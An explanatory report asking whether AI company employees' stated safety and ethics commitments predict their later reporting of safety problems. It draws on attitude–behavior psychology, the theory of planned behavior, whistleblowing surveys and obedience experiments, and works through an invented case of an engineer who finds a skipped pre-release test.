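# Do Stated Ethical Commitments Predict Whether AI Staff Raise Safety Concerns?

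## What is being predicted, and how prediction is measured

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence rely partly on their employees to notice when a system is unsafe and to tell someone who can respond. Outsiders see little of how a company tests a model before release, so much depends on whether employees speak up. Many employees say in staff surveys, interviews, pledges or open letters that ethics and safety matter to them. These statements, called stated commitments here, are usually easy to make. It is unclear whether they predict what the same person does later, when speaking up could put a friendship, a promotion or a job at risk. No published study appears to have followed AI staff from a stated commitment to a later act. The evidence comes instead from neighboring fields, mainly psychology and research on whistleblowing in other industries, and from the public record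 of what AI staff have done.

Suppose an engineer at such a company ticked "strongly agree" beside "Safety comes before release dates" in the annual staff survey. Eight days before a model's release, she opens the test records and finds no result for a required test, which checks whether the model gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Her manager, whom she likes, has already signed a summary that lists every test as complete. She also isn't sure the test was missed, because another team may have run it and filed the result elsewhere. How well does her survey answer predict what she will do next?

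### From a value to a report

Her survey answer expresses a general value. In psychology, an attitude is how favorably a person judges something. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) separates attitudes toward broad targets, such as an institution or a policy, from attitudes toward performing a particular act. "Safety matters" expresses an attitude toward a broad target, while "Telling the head of safety about a missing test would be right" expresses an attitude toward reporting. An intention is a plan or readiness to act, such as "If I find a missing test, I will tell the head of safety," and the report is the act of telling.

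A person can have any of these without the next. The engineer may care about safety and still think it disloyal to go over her manager's head. She may think reporting is right but plan to leave it to a colleague who knows the test better. Or she may fully intend to report but not do it, because on Monday she finds that the release meeting has moved to Tuesday and everyone is busy. The theory of planned behavior, the best-known model of these links, also includes social pressure and the person's sense of control.

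Surveys often measure the general value and leave readers to infer whether someone would report a concern. Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility explains why that inference is weak. Any act has four elements: the action, its target, the context and the time. For the engineer, these are reporting, the missing test, her own company, and the eight days before release. An attitude measure should predict an act better the more closely it matches the act on these elements, and "Safety comes before release dates" leaves most of them unspecified.

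An attitude measure may fail to predict behavior even when it closely matches that behavior. In a 1937 study that Ajzen and colleagues describe, the psychologist Stephen Corey measured students' attitudes toward cheating and then let them score their own tests. He found almost no relation between their attitudes and their cheating.

### The possible acts and their costs

In rough order of typical cost, the engineer could do any of the following.

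| Act | Who learns of the problem | Typical cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the test in a meeting | Her team | An awkward moment |
| Escalate: go above or around her manager, inside the company | Senior staff | Her manager's trust |
| File a report through a formal channel | Compliance or legal staff | A written record, perhaps with her name on it |
| Refuse to work on the release | Her team and managers | Her standing, perhaps a promotion |
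| Resign | Nobody, unless she explains why | Salary and unvested shares |
| Tell a regulator | A government body | Legal risk, perhaps her job |
| Go public | Everyone, including future employers | Her job, legal risk and possibly her career in the field |

Several of these acts count as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli (1985) gave the definition that most researchers use: a current or former member of an organization discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act. The disclosure can be internal or external. Someone who asks in a meeting about what they suspect is an innocent filing error raises a concern but doesn't meet this definition. The word "illegitimate" is especially important at an AI company, where skipping a safety test may break the company's own policy without breaking any law.

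Proposals for AI oversight tend to follow a similar order. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside AI companies report significant concerns to a senior safety employee, serious or unresolved ones to an independent oversight body, and exceptional ones to government. Formal channels can carry more risk than their place in the table suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company only partial credit for its "Raising Concerns Policy", which guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. Legal protection is uneven for staff who report at the higher levels. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, and private companies build most of the large models.

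*Internal vs. external whistleblowers* (1998), an analysis of 33 cases, found more extensive retaliation against people who had gone outside the organization than against those who had stayed within it. All 33 had lost a job for reporting, so the cases cannot show how often either route leads to dismissal. Witnesses follow the order only loosely when choosing where to report first. In 2009 US data from the Ethics Resource Center's *Blowing the Whistle on Workplace Misconduct* (2010), 46% of those who reported misconduct went first to their supervisor, 29% to higher management, 3% to a hotline, and 4% outside the company.

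The order will also differ between people. An engineer with savings and two job offers may find resigning easier than a month of conflict with her manager, and a confidential tip to a regulator may feel safer than an open refusal.

### Why a commitment may predict only the cheap acts

Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, build a theory of attitudes on such an ordering. They treat an attitude as the amount of difficulty a person will accept for the sake of something, where difficulty includes effort, time, money and the discomfort of breaking a social norm. Someone who performs a difficult act will usually perform the easier ones too, but the reverse does not hold. Marking a box on a survey is about as easy as an act can be, so the engineer's "strongly agree" is little evidence of which harder acts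 she would perform.

Kaiser and Wilson express this with the Rasch model, which comes from the theory of ability tests. If θ is the strength of a person's commitment, δ the cost of an act and p the probability that the person performs it, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

In an invented example, two engineers have commitments of 0 and 2, and asking in a meeting has a difficulty of 1. Under the model, the less committed engineer has a 27% chance of asking and the more committed one has a 73% chance. If going public has a difficulty of 6, their chances of doing it are about 1 in 400 and 1 in 56. Commitment still raises the chance, but a prediction of silence would nearly always be correct for either engineer.

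A rival account, which Diekmann and Preisendörfer (2003) call the low-cost hypothesis in *Green and Greenback*, holds that values influence behavior less as acting on them demands more sacrifice. They found support for it in a survey of 2,307 people in Germany, where environmental concern guided behavior mainly when acting required little sacrifice. The two accounts lead to different predictions about the rare person who goes public. If Kaiser and Wilson are right, that person probably comes from the most committed staff, even though most committed staff stay silent. On a strict reading of the low-cost hypothesis, commitment would barely help to identify that person, and savings or a sympathetic lawyer might matter more.

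A broken promise does not prove that the commitment was weak. In an experiment, Ajzen and colleagues asked people whether they would give money to a scholarship fund, first hypothetically and then for real. Some agreed only when the question was hypothetical, but their attitudes toward giving were no less favorable than those of the people who paid.

### Correlation, R² and base rate

In a hypothetical group of 100 engineers who have each found a skipped test, 50 scored high on a survey of commitment to safety and 50 scored low. Thirty of the high scorers and 20 of the low scorers report the problem. A correlation, written r, summarizes this pattern as a number between −1 and 1. It is 0 if the score doesn't help distinguish reporters from non-reporters, and 1 if every high scorer reports and no low scorer does. In this example, r is 0.20.

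The square of that number, R², is the share of the variation in one measure that another accounts for. In the example it is 0.04, or 4%, which corresponds to a reporting rate of 60% in one group and 40% in the other. A safety manager would want to know about that difference, but an R² of 4% also means that the score is a poor guide to whether any one engineer will report.

How well a survey predicts behavior depends heavily on whether it asks about a specific act or about general attitudes. Ajzen and colleagues cite a 1995 meta-analysis by Stephen Kraus of eight studies that compared the two. Attitudes toward the specific act correlated with the act at 0.54 and general attitudes at only 0.13, which means they accounted for 29% and less than 2% of the variation in behavior. General attitudes are better at predicting broad patterns of behavior. In a 1974 study of religious behavior, they correlated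 between 0.61 and 0.71 with a count of 100 different acts, although they typically predicted any single act poorly. By analogy, an engineer's agreement that "safety comes first" might help predict her conduct over several years but be of very little use in predicting what she does in the eight days before one release.

The base rate is how often an act occurs in a group. Half of the 100 imaginary engineers reported, so the base rate of reporting is 50%. If one of the 100 also went to the press, the base rate of going public is 1%, and a forecaster who predicted that nobody would go public would be right about 99 of them without using any survey data.

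A very low base rate also lowers the correlation. In a group with equal numbers of the two kinds of engineer from the Rasch example, commitment correlates at about 0.46 with asking in a meeting but only about 0.08 with going public, even though higher commitment multiplies the odds of each act by seven. Kaiser and Schultz (2009) raise this problem in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship* against the claim that attitudes stop affecting behavior when acts are hard. Across five studies of environmental behavior, they found an average correlation of 0.54 and judged that the weaker correlations for very easy and very hard acts were probably an artifact of measurement.

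*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, a meta-analysis by Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005), found an average correlation of 0.30 between attitudes and behavior when an act was well above average in difficulty and people felt well above average pressure to perform it. The correlation is probably lower in cases like the engineer's, where the pressure is to stay silent.

### Why only witnesses can reveal the link

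A witness is someone who has seen or suspected wrongdoing or danger and so has something to report. An engineer who never opened the test records won't file a report, however brave she is, so her silence can't be used to judge her commitment.

People who saw nothing to report are numerous enough to distort any count that includes them. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries. Across countries, the median share of employees who observed misconduct in the past year was 65%, and the median share of those observers who reported it was 72%. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate that, of every 100 employees, about 47 reported something, 18 saw something and kept quiet, and 35 had nothing to report. Someone who counted all 53 non-reporters as silent would be wrong about two-thirds of them. Including people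 who saw nothing can also weaken a correlation. If the 100 imaginary engineers worked among 900 colleagues who saw nothing, half of them high scorers, the correlation across the whole staff would fall from 0.20 to about 0.05.

Witnesses also differ in what they saw. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organizations. Witnesses were more likely to report when they had convincing evidence, when the wrongdoing was serious and when it affected them directly. A fair comparison therefore requires committed and uncommitted people who saw similar evidence of similar danger. This is hard to arrange, because commitment may affect what people notice. For example, a committed engineer might read the logs carefully and find faint signs of trouble that few people would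 report, while an indifferent one notices only blatant cases that almost anyone would report. Committed witnesses could then have a lower reporting rate, which could be mistaken for evidence that commitment discourages reporting.

### Who acts, how many act, and what causes action

Testing whether stated commitment predicts who acts requires a statement and a record of later conduct from the same person. A famous study by the sociologist Richard LaPiere doesn't meet this requirement. In the early 1930s he traveled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, and nearly every hotel and restaurant served them. When he later wrote to ask whether the same establishments would accept Chinese guests, almost all who replied said no. Ajzen and colleagues note that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who had met the couple. An anonymous staff survey has the same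 flaw when nobody can match each person's answers to any concerns they later reported.

Statements can predict which people will act without accurately predicting how many will. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes research in which 90% of eligible students said they would vote in a US presidential election, but only 61% did. Yet in one of the voting studies, students' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.51 with what they did, so those who expected to vote were clearly more likely to vote. The gap can be larger at work. *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior* (Wetherell and Pendell) gives figures from the polling company Gallup showing that nine in ten employees said in 2020 that they would report unethical behavior, but only 40% of those who knew of some reported it. These figures show that employees' promises overstated the reporting rate, but not whether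 those who promised to report were more likely to do so than those who didn't.

Finally, a company may want to know whether strengthening commitment would produce more reports. A correlation can't settle this, because something else may drive both commitment and reporting. The Ethics Resource Center found that 73% of witnesses in organizations with strong ethical cultures reported misconduct, against 55% in weaker ones. Managers who welcome bad news could plausibly make their staff speak more warmly about ethics and also make reporting safer. Stated commitment and reporting would then rise together even if neither affected the other. Experiments are better evidence. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 that had succeeded in strengthening people's intentions, by an average of 0.66 standard deviations. Behavior changed by an average of 0.36, a little over half as much. If an ethics course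 at an AI company raises survey scores on a general value, that value must still become an intention to report before behavior changes.

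## From attitude to intention to action: the theory of planned behavior

The psychologist Icek Ajzen developed the theory of planned behavior in the 1980s from the theory of reasoned action, an earlier model he had built with Martin Fishbein. In the earlier model, people form intentions from their attitudes and from what they think others expect, and then act on those intentions. This works well enough for acts that are entirely up to the person. Ajzen also wanted to cover acts that circumstances can prevent, so he added perceived behavioral control, which is how easy or hard a person believes an act would be.

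### The two equations

Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, treats an intention as a sign of how hard someone is willing to try. His model consists of two relations, which can be written as weighted sums:

Intention = w₁(attitude) + w₂(subjective norm) + w₃(perceived control)

Behavior = w₄(intention) + w₅(perceived control)

Attitude here means a person's attitude toward performing the act, and subjective norm means the social pressure they feel to perform it or not. Researchers estimate the weights from data, and Ajzen expected them to differ between acts and situations. An engineer's attitude might mostly determine whether she asks a question in a meeting, while what she expects colleagues to think might matter more when she considers going over her manager's head.

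Perceived control appears in both equations because it can affect both intention and action. People rarely plan to do what they think they can't, and those who feel capable tend to try harder once they start. Perceived control also stands in for actual control, which few studies measure. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, doubt that it is an accurate substitute, given the evidence that people have illusions about how much they control.

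Each influence on intention rests on more specific beliefs. A person's attitude toward an act depends on the outcomes they expect, how likely each one seems, and how good or bad it would be. The invented figures below illustrate this for the engineer's decision whether to tell the head of safety about the missing test.

| What she thinks escalating would do | How likely | How good or bad | Product |
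|---|---|---|---|
| Get the test run before release | 0.6 | +3 | +1.8 |
| Delay the release | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Damage her manager's standing | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 |

The products sum to −0.7, so her attitude toward escalating is slightly unfavorable, even though she cares more about the test than about either of the other outcomes. If she thought the chance of getting the test run was 0.9 instead of 0.6, the sum would be +0.2. Her values would be the same, but she would be more confident that senior staff would act, and a survey item such as "Safety comes before release dates" doesn't measure that confidence.

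The other two influences work similarly. Her subjective norm depends on whether her manager, her teammates and the head of safety would approve, and on how much she wants to go along with each of them. Her perceived control depends on what might help or hinder her, such as whether she can open the other team's records and whether she knows whom to call.

Norm and control can also outweigh a favorable attitude. Suppose the weights for attitude, norm and control are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, and each influence is measured in standard deviations from the staff average. An engineer who is one standard deviation above average on attitude but one below on both norm and control has an intention score of 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. She is slightly less inclined to escalate than the average staff member, even though she views escalating more favorably than most of her colleagues do.

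### Matching the intention to the act

Ajzen and Fishbein's compatibility principle applies to norm, control and intention as well as to attitude. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) distinguish intentions to achieve an outcome (goal intentions) from intentions to perform an action (behavioral intentions). The theory of planned behavior concerns behavioral intentions, such as "I intend to call the head of safety on Monday about the missing test," rather than goal intentions, such as "I intend to put safety first."

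A company can't ask about Monday's call in its annual survey, because nobody knows yet that a test will go missing. At best, it can ask a conditional question about a likely case, and the engineer has to imagine details she will learn only when she is in that situation.

How well people's answers predict their behavior also depends on the verb in the question. Armitage and Conner compared studies that had asked people what they wanted to do, what they intended to do, or what they predicted they would do. Attitude, norm and perceived control accounted for 54% of the variation in what people wanted, but only 32% of the variation in intentions and 34% in predictions. Combined with perceived control, however, wants accounted for only 22% of the variation in behavior, compared with 33% for intentions and 29% for predictions. The 22% is a rough figure because only three tests linked wants to behavior.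 Still, an employee who says "I want problems to come out" is probably telling the company more about her values than about what she will do.

### How well the model predicts

Armitage and Conner pooled 185 studies published by the end of 1997. On average, attitude, norm and perceived control together explained 39% of the variation in intentions. Intention and perceived control explained 27% of the variation in behavior, although only 63 of the studies measured behavior at a later date. Perceived control added only 2 percentage points to what intention alone explained. Results varied widely between studies, and the review covered only published work, which may favor positive findings.

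A year later Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies. Sheeran and Webb report an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and later behavior, which McDermott (2016) says means that intention explains 28% of the variance in behavior.

Newer estimates are lower. A 2011 review led by Rosemary McEachan covered 237 prospective tests of health behavior, which measured intentions first and behavior afterward. McEachan, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors*, restate its results. The model accounted for 44.3% of the variance in intentions but only 19.3% in behavior. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, averaged the results of six meta-analyses of prospective studies. Behavior correlated 0.42 with intention (465 studies) and 0.30 with attitude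 (426 studies), which correspond to about 18% and 9% of the variance in behavior.

In Armitage and Conner's review, the model predicted behavior better when participants reported it themselves (R² = 0.31) than when researchers observed it or took it from records (R² = 0.21). The review also describes a 1988 study of tax evasion by Hessing, Elffers and Weigel, in which attitudes and norms correlated with what people said about their taxes but not with official documents, even though the researchers had worked hard to keep respondents anonymous. An AI company that asked staff in one survey whether they value safety and whether they have ever raised a concern could get a similarly inflated correlation. Comparing staff's stated values with the company's own log of concerns would be a better test.

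Past behavior also accounts for some of the correlation. People who exercised last month tend both to intend to exercise and to do it. When studies control for past behavior, Conner and Norman's averages fall to 0.22 for intention and 0.14 for attitude. They warn that this may understate the influence of attitudes, because studies usually measure past and future behavior in the same way, which inflates the link between the two. But most engineers who find a skipped test will never have reported one before, so the lower figures may be closer to what a forecaster could expect.

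The same averages can be used to test the theory's central claim that attitudes affect behavior only through intentions. Attitude correlates with intention at 0.51, and intention with behavior at 0.42. If the claim were right, attitude should correlate with behavior at about 0.51 × 0.42 = 0.21. The observed correlation is 0.30, so part of the link seems to bypass intention. Conner and Norman reach the same conclusion for behavior in general, but when they control for past behavior, intention accounts for nearly all of the remaining link between attitude and behavior.

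If half the people in a group intend to act and half end up acting, a correlation of 0.42 means that 71% of those who intended to act did so, compared with 29% of the others. Intention would then be a useful predictor, but hardly any group of employees splits evenly on whether they would report a danger. Suppose 90 of 100 engineers say they would report a skipped test and 40 do, which is close to the proportions Gallup found for reporting unethical behavior among employees generally. Even if all 40 had said beforehand that they would report it, the correlation would be only 0.27, because another 50 said the same and kept quiet.

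### People who intend to act and don't

Intentions and behavior can fail to match in two ways. *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* includes a table of psychologists' names for the resulting groups. Applied to reporting, the groups are as follows.

| | Reports | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to report | Inclined actor | Inclined abstainer |
| Did not intend to report | Disinclined actor | Disinclined abstainer |

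Sheeran and Sheina Orbell found that inclined abstainers, people who intend to act but don't, were mainly responsible for the gap between intention and behavior. Sheeran and Webb cite later studies with equivalent findings, and Conner and Norman (2024) also describe the gap as asymmetrical. In Orbell and Sheeran's 1998 study of a health test, 57% of those who said they were willing to have the test did not have it within a year.

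If reporting follows the same pattern, a no to "Would you report this?" is more reliable than a yes. In the example of 100 engineers, only 44% of those who said yes went on to report, while all ten who said no stayed silent. In real data, a no would be less reliable than this, since some people who plan to keep quiet will speak up when a colleague asks them directly. Still, a company probably learns more from finding out that a third of its safety staff would not report a skipped test than from finding out that nearly all of them would.

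Some inclined abstainers never had a real chance to act. Prestwich (2015) calls this a problem of intention viability, meaning that a person can't carry out an intention without the necessary abilities, resources and opportunities. An engineer who lacks permission to open the other team's records may not be able to confirm that the test is missing.

Others could act but don't get started. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do something they had intended to do after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. People also miss opportunities to act, especially when these are brief or rare, when there is a deadline, or when they can't decide between several ways of acting. All of these apply to the engineer, who has eight days, may never have met this situation before, and could speak to her manager, the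 head of safety or the compliance office.

She may also have second thoughts when the moment comes. People who make plans while calm tend to underestimate how strongly they will feel later, and those feelings can keep them from doing what they firmly intended. In one study that Sheeran and Webb cite, patients who worried about an upcoming psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, even though they strongly intended to go. Dread of talking to her manager could plausibly have the same effect.

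### When intentions predict well

The most consistent sign that someone will carry out an intention is that it stays the same over time. Conner and Norman report a 2007 study in which intentions correlated with behavior at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable and at 0.27 among those whose intentions were not. In another study, people's intentions to eat healthily better predicted changes in their diet six years later if the intentions had held steady over an initial six months. Finding out whether an employee's answer is stable would take at least two surveys, some months apart, with each person's answers linked.

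Intentions also predict behavior better when they reflect a person's own view of the act rather than pressure from others, when the person feels morally obliged to act, and when they expect to regret not acting. These findings give some reason to expect committed safety staff to act on their intentions, since many of them presumably see reporting as a duty. Intentions tend to predict behavior less well when the act is difficult or conflicts with other goals. In a review of research on exercise, goal conflict weakened the link between intention and behavior in six of nine tests. An engineer who wants to report a missing test usually also wants to keep her manager's trust and see the model released.

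The evidence on perceived control is less clear. In early versions of the theory, Ajzen proposed that intentions lead to action more reliably when people feel in control. Armitage and Conner found 19 studies that had tested this properly, and nine of them supported it. People may be bad at judging how hard an act will be, in which case their sense of control would be a poor predictor of whether they can follow through.

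How people feel about an act seems to predict their behavior better than whether they think it is useful. Conner and Norman report that in McEachan and colleagues' review, ratings such as "pleasant" or "unpleasant" correlated with behavior at 0.30, and ratings such as "harmful" or "healthy" at 0.19. Surveys about ethics mostly ask whether reporting is right or valuable. They might predict reporting better if they asked how unpleasant it would be.

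Social pressure is similarly complicated. McEachan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people's intentions were more closely related to what they thought others approved of, while their behavior was more closely related to what they thought others did (0.34 against 0.28). An engineer might sincerely plan to report a concern because the company handbook encourages it, then keep quiet because she has never seen a colleague report one.

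Announcing an intention can make people less likely to act on it. Sheeran and Webb cite experiments by Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues on intentions that serve an identity, such as becoming a certain kind of professional. Participants were less likely to carry out such an intention when other people had noticed it, apparently because the recognition already made them feel that they had the identity. Signing a pledge or open letter on AI safety might have this effect on some signatories. It might also make later silence more embarrassing, and the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger when a job is at stake.

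### What happens when researchers change an intention

Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) reviewed 47 experiments and found that behavior changed a little over half as much as intentions did. Each experiment randomly assigned people either to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group, then compared what the two groups did.

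Conner and Norman report that treatments that changed intentions more also changed behavior more, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two effects. They also found that behavior changed more when participants had more control over the act and when researchers followed them for less than about three months. The effects were typically larger on objective measures than on self-reports, unlike in the correlational studies, so exaggeration by participants is unlikely to explain the result.

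Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions, by 0.07 on average, but still changed behavior by 0.20. The treatments must have worked partly in other ways, for instance by making people more confident that they could act. An AI company might likewise get more reports by making its reporting channel easier to use, even if its staff's stated intentions stayed the same.

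Later reviews had similar results, with some variation. In 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating, a change of 0.64 in intentions went with a change of 0.41 in behavior. In 11 experiments on exercise alone, a change of 0.45 in intentions produced a change of only 0.15 in behavior. In 2016, Sheeran and colleagues did the same analysis for attitudes, using 87 interventions that had succeeded in changing them. Attitudes changed by 0.47 on average, intentions by 0.48 and behavior by 0.38.

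All of these reviews except the last group of 15 leave out interventions that failed at the start. A review of 70 interventions based on the theory, whether or not they worked, found average changes of 0.24 in attitudes and 0.34 in intentions. A company planning an ethics course should expect results closer to these.

### The call to retire the theory

In 2014 Falko Sniehotta and two colleagues published an editorial arguing that it was time to retire the theory of planned behavior. Their main complaint was that some of its claims are false. According to Ajzen, everything else that affects behavior, such as age, income or surroundings, does so through the theory's own variables. Sniehotta and his colleagues cited consistent evidence that age, socioeconomic status, health and environment predict how much people exercise even after researchers control for those variables. They also objected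 that the theory does not explain inclined abstainers, who intend to act but don't, and gives little guidance on how to change behavior.

They relied partly on a 2009 experiment by Sniehotta, who randomly assigned students to receive different messages about their university's sports facilities. A message about the consequences of using them improved attitudes but affected neither intentions nor attendance. A message about other people's approval strengthened intentions but did not affect attendance. A message about what makes going easier or harder affected recorded attendance without changing perceived control or intentions. That last result should not have happened if the theory were complete.

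In *The theory of planned behaviour is alive and well*, Ajzen (2014) rejected the call to retire the theory. An article in The Psychologist sets out the defense that the theory is meant to predict and explain behavior, not to change it, and that many interventions failed because researchers applied it badly. The article also notes that the critics argued inconsistently. They complained that researchers protect the theory from disproof by blaming failed studies on poor methods, but they also cited experiments as evidence against it, which assumes that evidence can count against it. In another reply, *Extending not retiring the theory of planned behaviour*, Conner (2014) argued for adding to the theory instead of abandoning it.

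Hagger (2015), in *Retired or Not, the Theory of Planned Behaviour Will Always Be With Us*, introduced ten commentaries on the editorial and concluded that the theory had become a starting point for newer models. Later research has supported parts of the theory. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* describes a meta-analysis of 87 longitudinal tests that found links in the directions Ajzen proposed, even after accounting for the stability of each measure over time. But the data were correlational, and other studies have found that habits affect behavior independently of intentions.

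Ajzen's defense is reasonable as far as prediction goes, because a theory can forecast behavior without showing how to change it. But the critics' point about outside influences is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a survey to predict reporting. If an engineer's savings or immigration status affects whether she reports, beyond any effect on her intention, even a perfect measure of her intention would not capture that additional effect.

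### From exercise to reporting

Most of this research concerns health. The studies in McEachan and colleagues' 2016 review cover behaviors such as exercise, diet, condom use, drinking, smoking and screening, and Conner and Norman list the field's heavy reliance on health behavior among its weaknesses. Much of this behavior is private, requires little sacrifice and offers many chances to act. Someone who intends to run on Monday and doesn't can run on Tuesday, and a study that counts runs over a month will still find that intention and behavior match fairly well. The engineer has only one release to report on, and must do so in front of people who can affect her career.

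Some evidence suggests that the findings extend to other kinds of behavior. Conner and Norman cite a meta-analysis of 702 studies in which persuasive messages that fit their recipients' motives had similar effects on health, environmental, prosocial, political and consumer behavior. Intentions also matter more when behavior isn't habitual, and reporting a safety concern is far from habitual. In the experiments on attitude change, effects on behavior were larger for infrequent acts such as cancer screening than for frequent ones such as eating.

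The theory has also had some success with morally loaded behavior. Armitage and Conner describe a 1991 study in which Beck and Ajzen used it to predict cheating, shoplifting and lying. It accounted for between 12% and 55% of the variation in the behavior participants reported six months later. A separate scale measuring the tendency to give socially approved answers accounted for 5% of the variation in their intentions. Both the behavior measure and the scale relied on self-report, a particular weakness in research on dishonesty. Sebastian Oelrich has since applied the theory to whistleblowing.

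The average correlation of 0.42 probably overstates how well even a well-matched intention to report a safety problem predicts reporting, and a general statement about safety should predict it considerably less well. The health studies are little help in estimating how much less, because behaviors such as eating more vegetables seldom involve the pressure the engineer faces in defying a boss.

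## Experiments that compare predicted and actual defiance

Psychologists have staged situations closer to the engineer's, in which an authority makes an improper request or a stranger behaves badly. Usually they describe the situation to one group and ask what they would do, then place a second group in it. People in the first group nearly always expect to behave better than the second group does.

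### Recommending a harmful study to friends

In 2012 the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published an experiment that let people comply with an unethical request, refuse it or report it. It grew out of Stanley Milgram's obedience research of the 1960s. In Milgram's first study, 65% of participants followed an experimenter's orders to give a man what looked like lethal electric shocks. Bocchiaro and his colleagues replaced the shocks with a less harmful request and added a committee to which participants could report it.

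The participants were 149 students at VU University Amsterdam. Each met a stern, formally dressed experimenter, who asked for the names of a few fellow students and then described a study of sensory deprivation. He said that six people in Rome had been isolated, unable to see or hear, and that all of them had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on because stopping would have spoiled the data. He wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive, and a university committee was still deciding whether to allow it. He asked the participant to write a message persuading the named friends to take part, and mentioned paid work in the future.

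The experimenter left the participant alone for three minutes to think, then led the way to a second room, which held a computer, a mailbox and some of the committee's forms. The message had to be enthusiastic, include at least two words from a list of four that contained "exciting" and "superb", and leave out the harmful effects. The experimenter then left for seven minutes. A participant who thought the study was unethical could tick a box on a form and put it in the mailbox anonymously.

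The researchers also described this setup in detail to 138 other students and asked them what they would do and what the average student at their university would do.

| | Comply | Refuse | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for oneself | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Forecast for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| What participants did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

The forecasters were a little more realistic about other students than about themselves, but still badly wrong.

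Only 14 people (9.4%) reported the experimenter, and nine of them first wrote the message he wanted and then reported him in secret. An engineer at an AI company could similarly sign off on a release and then use an anonymous hotline, and her manager would count her among those who raised no objection.

The experimenter noticed that most of the 21 students who refused without reporting seemed to decide in the first room, then avoided conversation and eye contact and took little interest in the mailbox or the forms. The researchers suggest that these students may not have realized they could do anything more.

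Neither personality nor values clearly separated the students who reported from the rest. After the task, participants completed a questionnaire on six personality traits, including honesty and humility. They also made nine choices about dividing benefits between themselves and another person, which the researchers used to classify them as prosocial, individualistic or competitive. Students who complied, refused or reported did not differ significantly on either measure, or in gender or church attendance. Those who reported tended to have more religious faith, but the researchers regarded this as only a trend.

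This is weak evidence that character doesn't matter. Even if reporters differed from compliers by half a standard deviation on some trait, a simple comparison of the 14 reporters with the 114 compliers would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. The researchers wrote that they would have needed more than 250 participants. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer et al., 2024) notes that some of the nonsignificant correlations were medium-sized. The researchers also did not ask participants how much research ethics mattered to them, so the experiment did not test whether a stated commitment predicts reporting.

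### Harassing questions and a racist remark

Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man in his early thirties asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. They told the women to write how they would react rather than how they should. Of the women, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question, 16% said they would leave, and 6% said they would report him to a supervisor.

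The researchers then advertised a research assistant job and interviewed 50 women, who did not know they were in a study. Half got the harassing questions. All 25 answered every question, and none left or reported the interviewer. Nine politely asked him why he wanted to know, but most of them waited until the end, when he invited questions.

In an experiment published in 2009, Kerry Kawakami and colleagues compared how people expected to react to a racist remark with how people actually reacted. Participants who were not Black sat in a room with two male actors posing as fellow participants, one Black and one White. The Black man lightly bumped the White man's knee on his way out, and in some versions the White man then made a racist remark about him. Participants later chose one of the two men as a partner for a task. According to Discover Magazine's *People overestimate their reactions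 to racism*, between 10% and 20% of the people asked to predict their choice thought they would choose the White man, but 63% of the people who had been in the room chose him. The people in the room were also much less upset than the forecasters had expected to be.

These participants could have avoided the man without confronting him, since choosing another partner took almost no effort or risk. Effort and risk explain a good deal about who performs an act, but they can't easily explain this result. However, partner choice is an indirect measure of disapproval, and some participants may have disliked the remark but still thought the man would be good at the task.

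### Why the forecasts go wrong

People who imagine a confrontation tend to think much more about the principle at stake than about the pressure they would face. Bocchiaro's forecasters knew the facts but were not facing a stern man who was waiting for them to start typing. Participants who complied gave explanations such as "It was expected of me." *Self-regulatory processes in the appraisal of moral courage situations* used written scenarios to study how people judge such situations. People who valued benevolence and universalism more highly were more likely to see a norm violation, but how risky it seemed to intervene depended instead on traits related to handling stress. A survey of ethical values may therefore identify who will recognize that a skipped test is wrong, but reveal little about who will find it too risky to say so.

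Vanity probably adds to the error. Bocchiaro's forecasters expected to comply far less often than they thought the average student would, and The Psychologist describes a similar pattern in forecasts of giving to charity and cooperating with a stranger.

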